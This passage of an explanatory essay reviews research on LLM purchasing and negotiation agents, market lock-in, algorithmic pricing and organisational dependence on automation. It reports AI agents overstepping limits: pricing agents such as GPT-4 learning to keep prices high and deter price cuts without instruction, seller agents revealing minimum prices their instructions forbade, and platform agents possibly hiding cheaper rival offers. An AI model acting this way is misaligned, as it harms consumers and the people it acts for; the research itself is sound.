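A casual remark from the principal can also steer an agent. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave ten models questions about invented people and events, with a small collection of documents to search. In one test, the user suggested a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check. Accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points for both versions of GPT-5.6 tested, mostly because the agents found less of the evidence against the suggestion. One likely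 reason is that they searched for the suggested name by keyword, which returned documents containing it. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 showed no detectable loss. If a manager writes "we'll probably stay with A, but have a look around", some models may therefore search mainly for A and overlook the alternatives.

### The advantage of replying first

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues built a simulated market in which some agents acted for customers and others for restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive priced proposals and pay for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating, and told the agent to find all of them at the lowest price.

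The researchers scored each purchase as the order's value to the customer minus the price paid. They set that value at twice the average price of the items, or at zero if the purchase lacked anything the customer had asked for. So if a meal costs $11 on average, an agent that buys it for $10 earns its customer 12 points, but loses 10 if the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating the customer requested.

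When the search returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. But every model showed first-proposal bias, the tendency to accept the first offer received without comparing later ones. Agents chose the first proposal in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and rarely chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the advantage was only 4.5-fold in their mildest case, in which GPT-4.1 hired contractors and chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent.

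These rates measure what a seller gains by being early, not what the customer loses. If three proposals are equally good, a customer loses nothing by taking the first and saves time. Better evidence of harm comes from a separate test, in which the researchers raised the number of search results from three to a hundred. Customers' total gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose proposals may arrive early and win. If so, first-proposal bias would substantially reduce customers' gains, but the test did not separate its effect from that of agents simply handling long lists badly.

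Sellers who face such buyers have a strong reason to compete on response time. Suppose a contractor earns $100 a job and its customers' agents behave as GPT-4.1 did in the mildest case. Replying third brings in $13.30 per request on average and replying first brings in $60, so moving from third to first is worth up to $46.70 per request. If the agents never compare offers, cutting the price by $10 while still replying third would lower the average to $12. But only one firm can be first. If three rivals all pay for faster systems and end up equally quick, each wins a third of the jobs, and the only benefit to customers is getting replies a few seconds sooner.

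A fast seller also has little reason to keep its price down. In this market, an agent that accepted any proposal that left its customer better off would pay almost twice the average price. The experiment could not show whether sellers would exploit this, because the market was static and neither side learned from earlier rounds. Real customers might also drop an agent if they noticed it kept overpaying.

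All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have published a direct replication on newer ones. Related tests suggest the problem persists. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much extra an AI shopper will pay because of a marketing cue, also found a strong bias towards whichever option came first.

Xiao and Yu tested whether the order of search results affects an agent's answer. The agent's first search always returned the same three documents: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant. The researchers changed only the order of the two relevant documents. Putting the misleading document first made nine of the ten models more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by between 8 and 66 percentage points. For Opus 5 the increase was 26 points. The result for the tenth model, Claude Fable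 5, was unclear because too many responses were missing.

This seems to conflict with Microsoft's finding that the stronger models chose about equally among three identical businesses, whatever order the search listed them in. But Microsoft's agents could choose any of the three without doing worse, whereas here the documents contradicted each other and the agent could take only three actions, including the search. Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer when it opened the document with the right one, but it did so 43 per cent of the time when it stopped without opening that document. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 66 per cent of the trials in which it had opened the correct document, so making that model read more would not be enough.

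### Opening prices and anchors

In the packaging example, A's $1.18 may have influenced the final price as well as the choice of supplier. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the way an early number pulls later judgements towards it, even when it carries little information. Dozens of studies have found anchoring in people, and automated negotiators show something similar. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), higher opening prices from the seller generally led to higher final prices, and prices were lower when the buyer opened. The agents did not always keep the advantage an opening had given them. One buyer offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and then went back to $480, which few human buyers would do.

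An opening offer can be correlated with the final deal without causing it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared opening and final terms in 2,160 supply-chain negotiations, half opened by the buyer and half by the seller. The correlation was stronger when the buyer opened, especially on payment. But buyers' opening offers also varied with their private circumstances. A buyer with more to gain from a deal may open higher and settle higher for that reason alone, so part of the correlation probably reflects information rather than anchoring. The *MERIT* experiment is a cleaner test because it changed the opening price and held everything else fixed.

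Opening offers can also mislead a seller choosing among buyers. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller agent facing three buyers who all opened between $9.00 and $10.50. The agent negotiated only with the buyer who offered $10.50. That buyer could pay up to $25.40, but one of the buyers it ignored could have paid $40.11. After training with rewards for good deals, the agent quoted its list price of $34.99 to all three buyers before choosing one. In the example given, a buyer with a high budget then raised its offer from $10.45 to $18.00, while the others barely changed theirs.

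*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models with people in the same house sale. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. Two of the models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, played both sides and typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole $10,000 at stake. Sellers often revealed their minimum price early, although their instructions forbade it.

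To compare styles of bargaining, the researchers fitted a curve to each side's offers:

offer in round x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, so offers move from one level to another around a central value d, which the researchers call the anchor. The parameter b is half the distance between the two levels, a sets how abruptly the offers move, and c sets when they move. In a negotiation of T rounds, the main concession takes up about 1.32/(|a|T) of the rounds. For human buyers that share was about a third, so they held firm for most of the talks and then moved quickly. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers conceded steadily throughout, which makes their next offer easy to predict.

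The anchor d was $225,000 for buyers on all four models and about $230,000 for people. The models may simply have followed their instructions, since the buyer prompts that Shah and colleagues print, for versions of the sale with a strong or a weak buyer, give $225,000 as the target price. Shah and colleagues instead treat the result as a failure to judge the situation. Varying which side had more bargaining power gives stronger evidence of rigidity. With details of the house included, GPT-4.1-nano typically settled at $235,000 and GPT-4o-mini at $225,000, whether the seller had eager buyers waiting or was desperate to sell. All four models are old and small by current standards.

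Newer models have also struggled in a setting where people do well. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers, each with a private price limit, call out prices over five rounds. If the market works, they make six trades per round at about $2.00, a figure nobody knows in advance. With Smith's participants, the typical gap between actual prices and $2.00 shrank from 11.8 per cent in the first round to 3.5 per cent in the last. With GPT-5.4, it shrank only from 20.1 to 15.6 per cent. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did better, ending at 11.7 per cent.

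The opening offer strongly affected GPT-5.4's agents. When a seller made the first offer, the first buyer to respond almost always bid the most it could pay, which left it no profit. When a buyer opened, the first seller to respond likewise asked the least it could accept, though the rules required neither response. GPT-5.4 mini partly reversed this pattern, so it does not hold for all language models. Anchoring also may not explain the poor convergence, because GPT-5.4's agents spent many turns improving their offers by a single cent until the round ended. Still, repeated trading mostly failed to remove the chance effects of the opening with GPT-5.4, although it largely did so in Smith's markets.

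Automated negotiators can bargain differently from people without earning less. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several leading language models in the same games. The models bargained more conservatively, but the two groups achieved similar total gains.

### Persisting after a bad start

Suppose the agent has signed with supplier A, which then delivers late for three months. A person who chose A may keep ordering from it to avoid admitting a mistake. This is escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it. In the classic experiment, participants divided money between two divisions of a company. They gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

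Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted the task for OpenAI's o4-mini and ran it 6,500 times. The model's behaviour depended heavily on the role it was given:

| Role | Response after poor results |
|---|---|
| Sole investor who chose the failing division | Gave it $4.65 million of $20 million |
| Sole investor who inherited the choice | Gave it $5.18 million of $20 million |
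| Adviser to an executive who wants to reinvest | Supported the plan in 0 of 500 cases |
| Executive with an assistant, both played by the model | Kept favouring the failing division in 46.2% of cases |
| Two equal partners, both played by the model | Kept favouring it in 99.2% of cases |
| Executive whose career and finances depend on the failing division | Gave it 69% of $50 million |

As a sole investor, o4-mini cut its losses, and did so slightly more when it had made the original choice, the opposite of the human pattern. The adviser's record is harder to interpret because, after poor results, it also supported moving the money to the other division in only 12.6 per cent of cases, so it may have been wary of every plan.

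The conditions in which the model kept investing also have problems. For pairs, the paper reports that one of the divisions received an average share of 46 per cent in one group and 99 per cent in the other, but 49 per cent across both, which is inconsistent because the groups were almost equal in size. The last row combines sunk costs with personal incentives. The model played an executive who had championed the division for two decades, owned stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce and had a child's tuition to pay. Someone in that position might favour the division out of self-interest, without making any error about past spending. The experiment still suggests that giving a purchasing agent an elaborate personality is risky, and that adding another copy of the same model is a poor way to check the agent.

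Newer models can also persist with an unproductive line of search simply because they have seen a record of its failures. Xiao and Yu gave some agents a record of ten failed searches and others an equally long record of irrelevant searches, then measured how often each group switched to a more promising line. Eight of nine models switched less often after seeing the failed searches. The rate fell by 4 to 17 percentage points in seven of them, and from 87 to 23.5 per cent in the eighth, Qwen3-Next. Whether the researchers described the searches as the agent's own work or someone else's made no detectable difference.

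That last result affects how to correct a bad start. With people, one remedy is to hand the decision to somebody who has no mistake to defend. But a new agent that reads its predecessor's notes may continue the same course because the notes influence its decisions. The company might do better to give the new agent the delivery record and current quotes, and leave out the earlier agent's reasoning.

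### Consistent and wrong

A manager shouldn't be reassured if her agent picks the same option in ten test runs of the same purchase, as Mehta and Datta (2026) show in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*. They ran Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for evidence. At the fourth step of each run, they recorded the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it produces its next words. They then measured how similar these were across the ten runs of each question.

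When the hidden states were more alike, the runs also varied less in length (a correlation of −0.35). Much of this was because runs that retrieve the same documents tend to proceed in the same way, and the relationship disappeared on the harder questions. Similarity also did not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Of the 94 questions the researchers could analyse, the model was right in at least eight runs out of ten on 62. On another 21, it was wrong in at least eight runs out of ten and gave the same answer in at least six out of ten. Average similarity was 0.90 for the mostly correct group and 0.93 for the consistently wrong one, a difference small enough to be chance.

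Mehta and Datta use "premature commitment" to mean settling so early that the agent misses a useful correction. Their measure detects whether the agent has settled, but not whether it settled too early. They also tried telling the agent to commit to a strategy partway through. Its runs became 28 per cent less variable than with neutral text of the same length, but accuracy differed little, at about 91 per cent with the instruction, 90 per cent with the neutral text and 92 per cent with no added text.

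Ten identical purchases show that the agent is stable, but the manager has to compare A with other quotes to find out whether it was a good choice. The manager's impression is a weak substitute for that comparison. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with weaker agents got worse results but were often as satisfied as those with stronger ones, according to Practical Ecommerce.

### Prompts, forced comparison and sealed offers

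Changing the prompt is the least expensive remedy, but its effects are the hardest to predict. The preparation routine in the negotiation competition worked well, and removing a target price from the instructions may stop an agent from fixing on it. But the same instruction can have opposite effects on different models. Xiao and Yu tested agents after a user had suggested a wrong answer. Telling the agents to look for evidence against their leading answer raised accuracy by 30 points for GLM-5 and 23 for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax M2.5 opened more of the opposing evidence, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. A company that changes its model would need to test its prompts again.

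Forced comparison directly counters first-proposal bias by having the company's software stop the agent from accepting anything until three quotes have arrived or a deadline has passed. If quotes are spread evenly between $1.00 and $1.20, the first one averages $1.10 and the best of three averages $1.05, which saves $6,000 over 120,000 boxes. Waiting for ten quotes would save about $3,800 more. Each extra quote saves less than the one before and adds delay, during which some offers may expire. Microsoft's results with long search lists are another reason to keep the number small.

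The agent must still compare the quotes properly, and the evidence on this is fairly encouraging. When Xiao and Yu supplied all the documents in full at the start, document order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models. This setup changed several things, including the effort needed to read each document, so the result doesn't prove that a side-by-side table of quotes would work equally well. Shuffling the quotes before the agent sees them would at least stop suppliers from gaining an advantage by replying quickly, but it would not improve the agent's choice.

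With sealed simultaneous offers, each supplier submits one price by a deadline and the buyer opens them all together, so replying in two seconds has no advantage over replying in two hours. Suppliers cannot anchor on each other's prices, and there is no haggling for an opening price to influence. Struski and colleagues' results suggest that sealing offers would help, but they did not test this, because everyone in the market they studied could see the offers. Sealing offers also prevents the parties from discovering useful trades, such as a lower price in return for a later delivery date. That may be a small loss for standard boxes, but for a tenancy or a job, such trades could make up most of the possible gain. Nor does sealing offers correct an incomplete search, because a supplier that the agent never contacted cannot submit one.

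## How early advantages build up in markets where software agents trade

If the packaging agent overpays by two cents a box, the company loses $2,400 over the year and can try to do better next time. Such losses shape a market only if one deal changes the terms of later ones. That can happen when a trader with a better agent uses its gains to increase its advantage, when a standard or a shopping platform becomes hard to leave, or when sellers' pricing programs settle on high prices and keep them. The evidence is strongest for the pricing programs and weakest for the widening gap between traders.

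### Stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with real goods. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees of the company, which develops the Claude models, let agents trade their belongings. Each employee had $100 to spend and spent a few minutes telling Claude what they would sell, what they wanted and how their agent should bargain. The agents then haggled on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

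All the agents in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. The researchers ran three more markets in parallel, with the same people and goods, to find out how much a weaker agent disadvantages its owner. One of these also used only Opus. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the small model Haiku 4.5 instead.

For the same item, an Opus seller got an estimated $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid an estimated $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each effect was roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. The same person sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. The agents chose which deals to pursue, so Opus may have gained partly by spotting better opportunities. The estimates imply that switching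 both sides of a deal from Haiku to Opus moves the price by only 23 cents, so a better model's gain on price comes almost entirely from the other party.

The owners hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, and a larger group might have shown a clear preference for Opus. But these people could compare their results from all four markets side by side, which ordinary customers can't do. Tougher instructions didn't help much either. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices.

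Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated sales of cars, electronics and property between agents built on nine models. When the seller used DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, buyers using any of three weaker models paid 1 to 2 per cent more than a DeepSeek-R1 buyer did. Weaker sellers fared worse, taking in 9.5 per cent less on average against a DeepSeek-R1 buyer, and the oldest model, GPT-3.5, took in 14 per cent less. Zhu and colleagues describe this as lost profit, but the percentages refer to the prices paid, so the percentage loss in profit would be larger. The average sale was over $1.2 million in every pairing, so expensive property dominates these figures.

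They also found that agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, while agents with tight budgets bargained harder, which works against the idea that the rich get richer. The average discount differed by almost nine percentage points between budgets. But the weaker models sometimes agreed to pay more than their owner had, which hurts poorer customers most. The weakest did so in nearly 12 per cent of cases.

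All the models in both studies are now outdated, but this matters less than usual because the studies measure the gap between models, which can persist even as every model improves.

### When small losses add up

Suppose the packaging company spends $130,000 a year on boxes and pays 2 per cent too much because its suppliers have better agents. It loses $2,600 a year, or $26,000 over ten years. The total loss grows by the same amount each year and stops growing when the company gets a better agent.

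Losses compound only if they reduce what the loser can earn later. For example, two wholesalers might put all their money into stock every month and resell it. One makes 3 per cent each time. The other has a weaker agent and pays 2 per cent more for the same goods, so it makes only about 1 per cent. If they start with the same capital, the first has twice as much as the second after three years. This is an extreme case, since real firms pay out some of their profits and eventually run short of customers.

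The price of agents could also widen the gap. If the better agent costs an extra $20 a month and saves $2.45 per purchase, it pays for itself only if the user makes at least nine purchases a month. Frequent traders will buy it but occasional traders sensibly won't, so the occasional traders would regularly face opponents with better agents. People who can't tell that they are losing may not upgrade even when it would save them money.

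Neither study observed compounding. Project Deal lasted a week, and in Zhu and colleagues' study no money or reputation carried over from one negotiation to the next. The gap may also stay small. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that anyone can copy software at almost no cost, so good AI agents need not be scarce as good human negotiators are. If extra quality soon stops making much difference, they expect providers to offer agents free and earn their money from advertising or other products. Their main exception is bargaining that improves with more computing power, because whoever has more at stake could then buy a better negotiator for each deal.

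### Protocols, stored preferences and the choice of sellers

Agents from different companies need common formats to trade with each other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, gives AI models a standard way to use outside tools and data. In 2025 Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), for messages between agents, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), for proving that a person authorised a purchase. Linking ten agent makers to 300 shops would take 3,000 separate connections without a standard, but only 310 with one, because each company builds a single connection.

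A protocol becomes more useful to makers of agents as more shops support it, and more useful to shops as more agents support it. Economists call this a network effect. It has the same effect as the popularity bonus in Arthur's model, so an early lead could decide which protocol wins. But Arthur's adopters had to pick one technology, whereas a shop can support two. If a second connection costs $5,000 and brings in $8,000 of extra profit, the shop will add it, and neither protocol will drive out the other. MCP, A2A and AP2 also serve different purposes, so one company may well use all three.

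Lock-in seems more likely in payments, where banks, card networks and merchants must all accept the same proof of authorisation and agree on who pays for fraud. Companies are still working out these rules. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication, announced two working groups on agent payments in April 2026, in collaboration with Google and Mastercard. Visa, Mastercard, Google, Amazon and Perplexity have also announced partnerships for shopping by agent. These announcements show that large firms want a say in the standard, but they are poor evidence of how many purchases agents make.

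A customer's history with an agent can be harder to move than a technical connection. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between a "bring-your-own" agent, which the customer controls and takes from site to site, and a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to visitors for use on its own site. The bowling-shoe agent is easy to start using and can draw on the platform's private data, but the customer can't take it to a competitor, and it may favour whatever earns the platform most.

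Suppose the packaging agent has learned which suppliers deliver late and how much the manager will pay for speed, and this knowledge saves $300 a month. If a new agent would need six months to learn this at a steady pace, switching costs about $900 in lost savings. A rival agent that otherwise saves $50 a month more would take a year and a half to make up that loss.

If the manager switches agents, she can paste her own written instructions into the new one in a minute. But what the provider has inferred from her choices stays on its computers unless it agrees to hand the data over or a portability rule requires it to. Written instructions can still tell a new agent a lot about her preferences. Shahidi and colleagues describe an experiment in which online workers wrote a short account of the tasks they liked. A language model used these accounts to rank a large set of tasks, and its rankings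 were more accurate than people's own rankings of a smaller set. The old agent could also brief its replacement.

Whoever runs the agent can also decide which sellers it considers. A platform's own agent may never mention a cheaper offer elsewhere, and the customer would have no way of knowing. Because of first-proposal bias, the platform might not need to hide the rival's offer if it delivers that offer second. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers, without any agreement, separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping agents and harmed consumers.

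Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are fighting in court over whether customers may use an outside agent to shop on Amazon. Perplexity's browser, Comet, can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, and a judge temporarily barred the tool in March 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. A federal appeals court lifted the ban in August. It held that the customers, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's site, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under a law against computer hacking. The court left that ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues, as Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* notes, so Amazon may still win. Even if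 it loses, a ruling that outside agents aren't hacking would not require Amazon to make its site easy for them to use.

Shahidi told LaMontagne that either kind of agent could come to dominate. He said firms and regulators are making the relevant decisions now, and predicted that they will find them hard to reverse once they have set the defaults. The appeals court has kept both possibilities open for now.

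### The case that agents loosen lock-in

Despite these worries, Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make searching and comparing far easier, which should weaken established sellers. Many people keep an unsuitable phone contract because comparing tariffs takes an evening. An agent could compare every tariff every night. Advertising and page layouts that steer tired people may also have less effect on software.

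The saving could change the packaging company's behaviour. Suppose that finding and setting up a new supplier takes 40 hours of staff time at $50 an hour, or $2,000. A quote that is one cent lower saves only $1,200 over the year, so the company stays with its current supplier. If an agent cuts the work to four hours, switching costs $200 and is worth it. That supplier then has to keep its price within a fraction of a cent of its rivals'.

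Economists made a similar prediction about the internet, and it largely failed. Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge that prices for similar goods still vary widely online. Some sellers deliberately made their offers harder to compare. Easier search also helped customers find the exact product they wanted, which let its seller charge more. Sellers will probably try the same things with agents.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents* that when shopping agents misjudge what their owners want, market prices stay undistorted only if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. These conditions would not hold if a few AI models served most buyers and all leaned towards the same marketplace. Hadfield and Koh also describe an economic model by Annie Liang in which an agent searches an unlimited number of possible partners for its owner. In that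 model, when enough characteristics matter, small errors about the owner's tastes add up, and the owner would do better to meet two candidates in person.

The optimistic account fits cardboard boxes well because few of their characteristics matter. It fits less well where tastes are hard to put into words, or where the seller also supplies the agent. Microsoft's results with long search lists also suggest that easy search does not guarantee a good choice.

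### Pricing programs that settle on high prices

Easy comparison helps buyers only if sellers compete on price. Sellers can avoid competing without any agreement if each expects the others to punish a price cut. Suppose two shops each earn $10 a day at a high price. One cuts its price and earns $15 that day, but the other responds with a three-day price war in which each earns $5 a day. The shop that cut its price makes $30 over the four days, when it would have made $40 by keeping the high price. If the other shop never reacted, cutting the price would be more profitable.

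Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs can discover this pattern by trial and error. In their main experiment, two identical firms choose from 15 prices, round after round. Each firm's program keeps a table with one entry for every combination of the last two prices and its own next price, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. An entry estimates the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each round, the program corrects the entry it has just used:

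new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The number α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much the future counts. Calvano and colleagues mostly used 0.15 for α and 0.95 for δ. The programs begin by choosing prices at random and gradually switch to those with the highest estimates. They start with no information about the market, exchange no messages and have no instructions to cooperate.

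The researchers scored profits on a scale from 0 per cent, for full competition, to 100 per cent, for a single owner of all the firms. The programs averaged 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the other cut its price by about 13 per cent in the next round. The two then usually returned to their original prices after five to seven rounds. More than 95 per cent of such cuts left the firm that made them worse off.

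*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) questions whether this is punishment, since the programs may just have learned to return to their usual price after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues have good evidence against that explanation. After a small forced price cut, both programs charged even less than the cut price before recovering, which a simple return to the usual price would not produce. When the programs had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish a price cut, profits stayed close to the competitive level.

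Identical programs in identical markets also settled at different prices, depending on what each had happened to try early on. When both settled on the same constant price, it ranged from 1.62 to 1.97. The settled prices were hard to dislodge, since in 92 per cent of runs the pair returned to them from every possible combination of starting prices.

The experiment's main weakness is how long the programs took to settle. In one typical setting, they needed 850,000 rounds on average, which would take eight years at one price every five minutes. Profits rose long before that, and firms can train programs in simulations first, but a business may still be unwilling to wait.

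This objection mostly doesn't apply to language models, because they need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of two competing firms for 300 rounds. They told it to maximise long-run profit and said nothing about cooperating or retaliating. They compared two sets of instructions, and prices ended up above the competitive level with both. With the set that stressed profit, the firms together earned almost as much as a monopolist would. Prices were lower with the other set, which mentioned that a lower price usually sells more.

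The agents also wrote notes for their next turn, and some included warnings against starting a price war. When Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with such a warning, the agent set higher prices. So these warnings were part of the cause of the high prices, though there may be others. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 on a high reasoning setting, and prices again ended up above the competitive level.

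Evidence from real markets is harder to obtain because firms rarely disclose how they set prices. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations after pricing software arrived in 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose where both adopted the software, according to *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), which also cites similar findings for online pharmacies. The rise in margins where both stations used the software suggests that the programs were reacting to each other. But margins alone don't show whether the programs punished price cuts, as programs did in the laboratory, or whether the stations that adopted them differed in some other way.

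More firms are using such software. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that the share of pricing jobs that involve AI had grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that prices rose faster relative to costs at firms that adopted AI pricing. They also report that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, and programs that learn separately leave no agreement to find. The best-known American case involves more tangible conduct, the use of competitors' data. RealPage's software recommends rents to competing landlords, and in November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would restrict its use of their recent confidential data. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official in criminal antitrust enforcement, warned companies using less obvious methods that "the model did it" does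 not count as compliance. A merchant may find that standard hard to meet, because a chatbot that would keep prices high in practice may answer that it would not collude, without any intent to deceive. Investigators do have one advantage that they lack in cases involving people because, as Calvano and colleagues point out, they can demand a copy of the program and test how it responds to a price cut.

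### Whether prices fall when a firm replaces its algorithm

A temporary price cut changes little, because the programs restore the old price within a few rounds. Replacing one of the programs disrupts them more. When Calvano and colleagues took programs that had already settled and paired each with a program it had not trained with, the profit score fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, so the cooperation depended almost entirely on the particular partner. The score then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level, in less than a tenth of the time the programs had originally needed.

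Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, found the same collapse when they moved programs out of the setting in which they had learned, but prices did not recover, even after many more rounds. In some of their markets, prices stayed high after the move when the programs could react only to their own past prices. Such programs learn simpler strategies, which work with a wider range of other programs. Eschenbaum and colleagues therefore advise regulators to watch for firms that coordinate the design of their programs.

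In both studies, a new partner breaks the pattern at first, but the results differ on what happens next. Relying on the break to last would be unwise, especially with language models. When Fish and colleagues gave the two firms' agents different instructions, both still charged high prices. Those agents started together, so the experiment doesn't directly test replacement, but they were new to each other and still reached high prices within 300 rounds.

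The effect on prices also depends on what the replacement program does. If it never punishes price cuts, the firm's rival has a reason to cut, and prices should fall. If it is a newer program of the same kind as the old one, there may be only a short price war. Lamba and Zhuk's theoretical model in *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) has a gloomier result, that some collusion is inevitable. Each seller chooses a rule for responding to the other's price and is bound by it until the next chance to update. Collusion follows because each seller knows that the other's rule will respond mechanically. Schelling made the same point about commitment, but here customers bear the cost. Calvano and colleagues doubt a closely related argument because it assumes that each program can read the other's rule while that rule stays fixed.

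Lower prices also help only future customers. If a regulator makes a petrol station replace its pricing software, drivers who have already overpaid get nothing back unless they also win compensation. Designing the software differently from the start would avoid overcharging them. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* proposes changing the learning rule to penalise strategies based on threats, and proves that high prices sustained by such threats cannot last under the new rule. But a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to adopt it unless required to.

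## How organisations come to depend on automated decisions

A firm can quickly replace its pricing software if somebody there still knows how to set prices without it, but after two years of using it, the firm may no longer employ anyone who does.

The packaging company had three buyers when it first let an agent order its boxes. Suppose that in the first month, going back to manual buying would cost $1,000, because the buyers still phone suppliers and keep notes on who delivers late. After six months the agent handles nearly every order, so the company moves two of the buyers to other jobs and stops updating its purchasing handbook. Going back now means hiring and training two people, for another $20,000. (Their salaries were probably the main reason for buying the system, so the saving and the dependence come from the same decision.)

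The records change next. A buyer might have written that B got the order because A's last delivery was damp. The agent stores a supplier code, a price and a score of 0.82, so a new buyer can't tell what went wrong with A. By the end of the first year, recovering that knowledge would add $15,000 to the cost of going back. In the second year, the warehouse starts scheduling lorries from the agent's predicted delivery dates, and the finance department forecasts cash from its orders. Rebuilding those two connections would add another $30,000, bringing the total to $66,000.

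In the earlier example of option value, adopting a system at once beat waiting only if the company could drop a bad one for less than $25,000. Here it could do that after six months but not after a year. It may still be able to swap one agent for another fairly cheaply, since a new agent needs no buyers and can send the warehouse its dates in the same format. What the company has lost is the ability to manage without any agent, unless it has paid to keep a manual fallback in working order. (Writers on "gradual disempowerment" fear something similar for whole societies.)

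### Why each person checks less

Dependence on automated decisions is more worrying when people stop checking them. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) offers a theory of why they might stop. It describes five ways of using an AI system, ranging from reworking every answer until the user could defend it herself to accepting any answer without an obvious error. In between, the user develops the answer jointly with the system, audits each answer before using it, or checks only high-stakes decisions. Users move between these strategies depending on how competent the system seems, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes.

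These signals can reinforce each other. Suppose 4 per cent of automated decisions are wrong. A clerk who audits 100 decisions a week will find about four errors. If she cuts back to ten, she will find none in about two weeks out of three, and the software will seem to have improved. Hila expects users who mainly want to understand the answers to delegate more while things go well and pull back when errors appear. Users who mainly want output are likely to settle into accepting answers by default.

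Hila then extends Arthur's model of adoption to a population of such users:

payoff from delegating = P(n) / C + r × n

Here n is the number of people who delegate, P(n) is the quality of the result, and C is the time and effort it takes, which Hila calls the process cost. The term r × n is the popularity bonus from Arthur's model. Hila replaces Arthur's fixed private preference with quality per unit of effort, and lets quality fall as more people delegate, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

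The theory comes without numbers, but some invented ones show how it can work. A hundred colleagues write reports that draw on each other's reports. A checked report scores 90 for quality and takes three hours, which gives 30 points an hour. An unchecked report takes one hour, and its quality is 80 minus 0.55 for every person in the office who doesn't check. Each person also gains 0.1 points for everyone who works the same way, themselves included, because shared habits make it easier to pass work around. One person's payoff is then:

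| | This person checks | This person doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else checks | 40 | 79.6 |
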